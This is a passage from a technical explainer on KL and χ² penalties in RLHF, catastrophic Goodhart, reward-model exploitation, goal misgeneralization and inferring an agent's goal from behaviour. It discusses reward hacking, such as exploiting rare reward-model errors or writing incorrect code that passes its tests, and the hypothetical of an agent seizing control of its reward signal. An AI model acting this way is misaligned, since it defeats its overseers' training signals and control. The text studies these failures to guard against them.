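The KL penalty in RLHF compares the two policies' action probabilities, whereas the bound compares how often they visit each state and action. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A learner that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

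They prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot give a general guarantee. The result covers a broad family of divergences, including KL, and any increasing function of the average divergence. For each such penalty, there is a task with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalised proxy return but lowers the true return.

The proof uses a good state from which the agent can move permanently to a bad state with higher proxy reward. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy makes this move with probability 0.01 per step, and another policy makes it with probability 0.02. The KL divergence between their actions is only 0.004 per step in the good state and zero in the bad one. But the reference policy spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state, while the other policy spends about two thirds. Bringing γ closer to 1 and lowering both probabilities makes the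 divergence as small as desired while the change in visited states remains large.

This result concerns guarantees, so a penalty on actions can still work in a particular task. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty, estimating the χ² divergence with a network trained to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the reference policy's. The table gives median true returns over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

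| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every learner did much worse than its reference policy. The penalty that compared visited states and actions did better than the one that compared only actions in all four tasks, most clearly in the glucose task. These figures use the best λ for each penalty, chosen using the true return, which a designer would not have. The penalty on visited states and actions also worked over a wider range of λ, which matters more in practice.

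For a chatbot that gives one response to a prompt, the two comparisons are the same, because the whole response can count as a single action. The only choice left is between KL and χ². In an RLHF test where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the true score was 16.37 for the reference model, 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ². The difference between the last two is smaller than the spread between runs with KL. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the comparisons to differ once developers trained models over several turns or with tools, because early actions then affect later situations.

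### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail even for single responses. They write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error and ask how likely very large errors are under the reference model. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−kt) for every k > 0. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

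The proof raises the total probability of all responses with a reward above t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the log of the factor by which it grew. For example, let c be 10 and t be 10,000, so the new probability is 0.001. If the reference model's probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, or 10⁻¹², the divergence is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02. At t = 1,000,000, it is 0.0003. If the reference probability falls exponentially as e⁻ᵗ instead, the divergence is about 10 for both values of t, because the log grows about as fast as the new probability shrinks.

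In the heavy-tailed example, the learner behaves like the reference model 99.9% of the time and exploits an error in the reward model the rest of the time. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, the learner's average true value stays close to the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

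They also prove that lowering λ towards zero raises the expected true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit, and the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Independence is a strong assumption, and the result can fail without it. Suppose the true value follows a bell curve around zero, and the reward model makes errors only on responses with a true value between −1 and 1. If these errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest proxy rewards come mostly from these responses, and selecting ever higher rewards brings the average true value back to zero. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero for every true value.

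To see which case applied in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores that one of them gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and normal distributions are light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these inputs 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 and add more than 13 to its KL divergence, so that input is useless as an exploit. A stronger search might find better ones, and reward models trained since 2024 could have different errors.

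The theorem also does not imply that training will find the harmful policies. Kwa and colleagues note that many other kinds of policy also have high shaped rewards, and that which one a learner reaches depends on how training proceeds. A bounded reward rules out this failure, but clipping a reward to bound it can introduce a new flaw. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

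A χ² penalty is much harder to evade in this way. In the example with t = 10,000, the KL divergence is only 0.02, but √χ² is about 1,000. At t = 1,000,000, √χ² is about 10,000. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the average error can grow for a given χ², provided the error has finite variance.

### A reference model that can't rule things out

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question how reliable the reference model is as a guide. A reference model often learns by predicting what people wrote, so it only approximates them. Even if the approximation is close, a learner that stays close to the model can still do things those people would never do.

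A learner can have a small KL divergence from a model that imitates a person and still have a large one from the person, because KL divergence does not behave like an ordinary distance. Suppose a person never takes some harmful action, but a model imitating that person gives it a probability of 0.001 because the training data do not rule it out. A learner that takes the action with probability 0.01 has a KL divergence of only 0.014 from the model but an infinite divergence from the person.

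The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Cohen and colleagues prove that once a new kind of event occurs, some policy can from then on get nearly the highest possible reward with a limited total KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the event, not on how long the agent acts afterwards.

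The proof starts with any explanation of how the people behave and adds an instruction to maximise reward once the new event has happened. If the instruction takes Δ bits, the imitator initially gives the altered explanation at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two explanations make the same predictions until the event occurs, so earlier data can't change this ratio. The imitator therefore still gives reward maximisation at least about a 2^(−Δ) share of the weight, and a learner that then maximises reward has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits. For Δ = 100, that is 69 in the natural-log units used elsewhere, or less than 0.07 per token over a text of 1,000 tokens.

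More training data helps little. It makes some events familiar, so the simplest new event takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that description grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The cloned robot guides in earlier experiments failed because they were too confident in situations unlike their training data, whereas this imitator is suitably uncertain in new situations and the learner exploits that uncertainty.

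To conclude that this is dangerous, one must also assume that near-maximal reward requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward signal, and that the agent can find and carry out such a plan. The theorem proves that a policy exists, but not that training would reach it, and no real network is an ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. In their experiment, the Mixtral language model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the learner exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

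One possible reply is to change the closeness metric. Cohen and colleagues argue that some alternatives are much worse than KL. For example, limiting the total variation distance to 0.01 lets the learner do anything about 1% of the time, even if the guide is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Their proof does not show that a tight limit on χ² would fail, because the same reasoning guarantees only that χ² is at most about 2^Δ, which is far too large a bound.

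They propose changing the guide to an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that it doesn't have to assign probability to actions the people might never take. Like the ideal imitator, it takes too much computation to calculate exactly, and they had no practical version to test.

### Small or absent penalties in recent training

Two research recipes from October 2026 use little or no penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Cui and colleagues used a KL penalty towards the starting model in their distillation experiments, with a weight of only 0.001. *Guided-RLVR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on mathematics and programming with no KL penalty. Its reward depends mainly on whether an answer is correct, which a program can check.

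The analysis of correlated proxies suggests one reason this could be sensible. The recommended weight is proportional to √(1 − r²), so it falls towards zero as the reward becomes more accurate. A check for correct answers is usually closer to what the designer wants than a prediction of human approval is, and a reward of 0 or 1 cannot have heavy tails. But an incorrect program that passes its tests would earn full reward, and without a penalty the learner has no incentive to avoid writing one.

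Training without the penalty still limits how fast the learner changes. Yang and colleagues use a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion from its value in the version of the learner that wrote the samples. Training regularly replaces that version with a newer one, so the clip doesn't pull the learner back to where it started.

A learner can also stay near its starting model because it learns only from text it has sampled. If a method of solving a problem has a probability of 1 in 10,000, ten samples will include it at most 0.1% of the time, so training can rarely reinforce it. Yang and colleagues found that responses sampled in ordinary training clustered around a few patterns, even with no penalty for departing from the starting model. They added a small network that makes words such as "However" or "Since" more likely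 at uncertain points between sentences. The resulting models scored 1.1 to 2.8 points higher on average than the best alternative in each of four comparisons.

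## What behaviour can show about the trained agent's goal

A trained agent may not aim to agree with its guide, even when an imitation term makes copying the guide optimal. Researchers disagree about how far the training objective determines the agent's goal. Ordinary behaviour often doesn't reveal this goal, because an agent that pursues the task and one that copies a good guide act the same way.

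### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

One view is that the agent's goal can be inferred from the training objective. Training repeatedly changes the network in ways that raise its return, so the trained network should pursue return. On this view, a guided learner pursues both the task and agreement with the guide, weighted by λ. Convergence theorems seem to support the argument. Value iteration, for example, passes the value of a highly rewarded state back to the states before it, then to the states before those, until the best policy heads for the reward from any state.

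Alex Turner argues against this position in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his account, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. When an agent is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, its network has probably been processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens those computations. If the network was not computing anything about reward, training could not strengthen a pursuit of reward.

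Turner also answers arguments that trained agents will pursue reward. Convergence theorems assume far more exploration than any real agent does, and training that selects for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, an agent that heads for red objects earns as much reward as one that pursues reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that pursue it.

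In most of the methods described so far, the guide's action affects the learner's reward, but the learner does not observe it. A rocket's network, for example, receives speed and tilt and learns which engine commands to give in response, so it could act exactly like the guide without representing a guide. A learner trained with TIGER, by contrast, sees the target that its guide has set, so it can directly learn to move towards targets.

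Both positions can explain why the bicycle agent rode in circles when circling earned reward. On Turner's account, it circled because training had strengthened circling. The positions differ over what happens once circling no longer earns reward. An agent that pursued reward, and could tell that the reward had gone, would do something else, while an agent with a trained habit would keep circling until further training weakened the habit.

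Turner limits his argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy by trial and error without learning a model of the environment. He leaves open how it applies to language models trained on text before reinforcement learning. That text discusses rewards, so these models may well already have computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner accepts that some people pursue reward for its own sake, and he concludes only that pursuing reward is not the default outcome.

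*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay also published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the rival positions share a justification, which is that an agent with any of the proposed motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Success in training therefore does not show which of these motivations an agent has. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that agents that behave identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motivations. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, though this omission matters little for a rocket controller.

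### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Several reward functions usually fit the same policy, because an agent can have different reasons for doing the same thing (Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

Skalse and colleagues prove which reward functions are consistent with an agent's behaviour, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent sees the full state. They also assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows both how the environment works and how the agent's reward determines its choices.

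Suppose the agent is optimal and takes every optimal action at least some of the time. The observer can then rule out only those rewards that would make a different set of actions optimal. In a known task, an added reward is harmless exactly when it leaves the set of optimal actions unchanged, so a harmless imitation term cannot be detected from optimal behaviour. For example, suppose a guide takes the single best action in every state of a corridor. A reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for departing from the guide then produce the same policy, so no amount of observation would show which one the agent was maximising.

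An agent's behaviour shows more about its goal if the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus the value of the best action, and β measures how consistently the agent chooses well. Mistakes that lose more value are then rarer, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how much value it loses. Even so, Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of change to the reward cannot be detected from this behaviour: potential-based shaping, and moving reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the average the same. The result also holds for agents that maximise return plus a bonus for randomness.

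Mistakes can therefore distinguish an agent that pursues the task from one that pursues imitation, even where the guide is always right. Suppose β = 10 and there are two states, each with two actions. The wrong action reduces task return by 0.01 in the first state and by 0.5 in the second. An agent that pursues the task errs 48% of the time in the first state and 0.7% in the second. An agent that loses 0.1 for any departure from the guide errs 27% of the time in both. But this comparison depends on the assumed rule for mistakes, and a real network may also err more often in states that were rare in training.

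A KL penalty hides the guide's influence differently. The penalty equals an added reward of λ ln π_g(a|s) plus a bonus for randomness, so an observer can infer at most the sum r + λ ln π_g from behaviour, not how much of it came from the task. In the earlier two-action example, the better action was worth 1 more than the other, the guide chose it only 10% of the time, and a learner with λ = 0.25 chose it 86% of the time. A learner with the same bonus for randomness but no guide would also choose the better action 86% of the time if it were worth only 0.45 more.

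Recorded episodes reveal less about the agent's goal than the policy itself does, because they contain only the states the agent visited. If the agent is optimal, its reward in unvisited states could be almost anything that doesn't make visiting them worthwhile. For example, recordings of a rocket that always lands correctly give little evidence about what it would do after a fault that never occurred.

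An agent's behaviour in one environment may also give no information about how it would value actions in another. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal chance. Rewards of 1 for reaching A and 0 for B have the same average as rewards of −100 and 101, so the agent behaves identically under both. If the action always leads to A in a new environment, its reward there is 1 under the first pair and −100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's next-state probabilities differ in the new environment, its average reward there could be any value. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state, so it would not apply to an observer who knew that the reward depended only on the current state and action, as an ordinary imitation term does.

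All these results assume that the observer knows the rule connecting reward to behaviour. A learner in the corridor that never discovered the shortcut would take the guide's longer route. An observer who assumed the learner was optimal would wrongly infer that it preferred that route. Inferring both the rule and the reward from the same behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate describe a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an algorithm favouring simple explanations will always allow degenerate solutions in this setting.

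Unlike an ordinary observer, the designer of a guided agent knows both terms of the training reward. If the agent pursues some weighted sum of the two, the only unknown is the weight, and the designer can narrow it down by observing the agent's choices when the task conflicts with imitating the guide. Skalse and Abate also cite work showing that data from several environments reduces the ambiguity. But the agent may have learned to pursue something that was in neither term.

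### Changed environments that separate two goals

Langosco and colleagues found several such cases by training agents in video games where two goals coincided, then changing the games. In their coin experiment, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it in testing. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see it, so they were not entirely indifferent to it.

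A further test showed that the policy and the critic had learned different things. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's values were highest just before the wall, but the policy went through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. An engineer who inspected only a guided learner's critic could likewise be misled about what the policy would do.

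In a maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem at test time, they went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked their way. Training had not determined whether colour or shape was the goal. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

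Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give more frequent feedback. An imitation term gives feedback at every step, whereas the task reward may arrive only at the end. If they are right, agreement with a guide is an easy substitute to learn.

An agent may score poorly in a new environment because it has a different goal or because it cannot act sensibly there, so a low score alone does not show that its goal is different. To distinguish these cases, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path is under two sets of explanations. One set assumes that the agent is trying to reach some square in a grid, and the other assumes that it follows an arbitrary rule without a goal. For an agent that reliably went to the place where its goal used to be, goal-directed explanations had a probability above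 99.9%. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple argument that training experience that distinguishes two goals may have no effect if there is too little of it. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere gets the best possible return in the levels without conflict and falls short by at most 1 in each of the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no greater than ε, it can stop at this policy.

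In one experiment, a mouse in a maze earned reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. The share of levels where the cheese was elsewhere, α, ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese unless α was about 10%. About 10% was also necessary in a version of the keys-and-chests game. When the competing goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough, so no single percentage is safe for every task.

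A guide's mistakes have a similar role in training. If a guide errs in 1% of training episodes, always copying it lowers average task return by at most 0.01, so training may not correct the habit. These experiments had no imitation term, and adding one would probably make the mistakes even harder to learn from, because the task reward would first have to outweigh the reward for copying.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing the training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in levels where the goals conflict, so the method selects those levels more often. The most flexible version, using exact regret, worked in all three games at every value of α tested above zero, but calculating exact regret requires a solver for the game. In the keys-and-chests game, the same method did worse than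 random sampling when it estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past attempts, because those attempts rarely included a good result. With a good enough estimate of the best return, a designer could use the same idea to find situations in which following the guide lowers the return.

### An agent that learned to follow an expert

The sphere-visiting agent described earlier, which followed both an expert bot and an "anti-expert", comes from *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). A separate loss trained its network to predict where the expert bot was. The bot vanished during some parts of training episodes, so the agent had to remember the route.

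To measure dependence on the bot, the researchers compared the agent's scores with the bot present throughout (A_full), present for the first half (A_half) and absent (A_solo). With E as the bot's own score, the measure is

½(A_full − A_solo)/E + ½(A_half − A_solo)/E.

An agent that ignores the bot scores about 0. An agent that can only follow the bot scores about 0.75, because it does as well as the bot when the bot is present, does half as well when the bot leaves halfway through, and earns nothing alone. An agent that follows the bot and then remembers what the bot did scores about 1.

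In small, flat worlds with four spheres, the measure first rose to 0.75, then approached 1, and finally fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. The agent had learned to follow the bot, then to remember its route, and then to find the order of the spheres by experiment and do better than the bot. The reward was the same throughout. When the worlds grew larger as the agent improved, the agent never became independent of the bot, and the measure stayed above 0.7. An agent tested early in training could therefore depend on its guide, even though more training on the same reward would make it independent.

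In another test, each order could be run in either of two equally good directions, and the bot demonstrated one of them. The agent chose the bot's direction in every lap it completed across 1,000 trials. The agent also followed the bot when the bot switched to a wrong route halfway through an episode. When the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then vanished, the agent continued along that route.

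Following the bot was reasonable in training, because the bot knew an order that the agent did not. This is a weaker explanation for following the anti-expert, because the agent could observe its own negative rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that the agent did far worse than a random policy, so its skill at navigating was making the outcome worse. The paper describes this behaviour as consistent with a goal of imitation, but does not claim that the network contains an explicit goal. It also mentions a suggestion to train with a wider range of bots, so that the agent learns when to follow.

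This agent learned to follow without any imitation reward, so if a guided learner follows its guide, the imitation term is not necessarily the cause. A fair test requires a second learner with the same observations and tasks but no imitation term.

### Proposed tests for a guided agent

The following tests are proposals for agents trained with an imitation term. The first test should keep the network fixed, because further training could change the disposition being measured. *Two notions of a goal* similarly distinguishes an agent whose training has ended, which only chooses actions, from one that is still learning, which chooses actions while feedback changes its goals.

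**The designer can test the learner where the guide is wrong.** In the corridor, shortcuts of different lengths can separate three possible goals. Suppose the learner trained with γ = 0.95 and a penalty of 0.05 for each step that differed from the guide's. It trained on many layouts, so it can recognise and use a shortcut. The designer then offers one new shortcut at a time.

| Route | Task return | Shaped return |
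|---|---|---|
| Guide's route, 10 steps | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Shortcut, 4 steps | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Shortcut, 6 steps | 0.77 | 0.51 |

An agent that pursues only the task takes both shortcuts, and one that pursues only agreement with the guide takes neither. An agent that pursues the shaped reward takes the 4-step shortcut but not the 6-step one. If the trained agent does the same and is otherwise optimal, its effective penalty per step is between about 0.027 and 0.061.

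A learner could also make those choices because it had learned a rule such as "take only very short shortcuts". Lengthening the guide's route to 20 steps would test this. That route would then be worth only 0.38, so an agent that pursues the shaped reward should accept the 6-step shortcut, while one with the fixed rule should still refuse it. If the learner wanders or gets stuck in any of these layouts, the result shows a lack of skill and is little evidence about its goal.

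The agent's choice of route cannot show whether it pursues reward as such, in Turner's sense. Testing this would require a situation where the agent could increase the recorded reward without completing the task or matching the guide, and had some way of knowing that it could. Most simple controllers don't know this, so their failure to exploit the reward signal would be only weak evidence that they don't pursue reward.

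If the learner can see the guide's suggestions, the designer can freeze the learner's network and substitute a guide that makes different but equally good choices, such as opening a door with the right hand instead of the left. A learner that switches hands at once has learned to use the guide's signal, while one that keeps using its left hand has either learned the old guide's habits or has its own reasons for using that hand. The designer can then substitute a guide that is clearly wrong. If the learner follows this guide despite being able to see that it is wrong, and the control learner does not, the imitation term probably caused the dependence.

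If the learner cannot see the guide, replacing it with a right-handed one has no immediate effect, and the designer has to continue training with the new guide. If the learner then gradually switched to its right hand, this would show that the imitation term still influences training, but not that the learner's goal had ever been to agree with guides in general. If the learner kept using its left hand, that hand's advantage in task reward might be larger than the imitation bonus, or the learner might have stopped trying its right hand.

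Setting λ to zero and continuing to train on the task reward alone shows how much of the guide's influence lasts without the imitation term. If the learner soon stops making the guide's mistakes and its task return rises, the imitation term was probably sustaining those mistakes. If nothing changes and the policy was already optimal for the task, the test gives no evidence about the goal, because maximizing task reward and imitating the guide would lead to the same actions.

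A learner that keeps making the guide's mistakes is harder to interpret, because it may have a persistent habit or may explore too little to find the better actions. Starting some episodes partway along the better route would help distinguish these causes. If the learner then quickly adopts that route, a lack of exploration was the likelier cause. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally counts a network as capable of a task if it needs only a little training to perform well, compared with learning from scratch. Comparing the guided learner with an untrained network given the same starting points would therefore show whether the guided learner already had the skill or was only now acquiring it.
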